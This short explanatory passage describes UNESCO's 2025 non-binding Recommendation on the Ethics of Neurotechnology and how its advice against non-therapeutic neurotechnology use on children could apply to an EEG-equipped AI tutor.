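UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It advises against using neurotechnology on children and young people for non-therapeutic purposes, because their brains are still developing. Read literally, that covers an AI history tutor that uses an EEG headband, even if the parents have consented. The recommendation is not binding, so it takes effect only where governments write it into law or schools choose to follow it.
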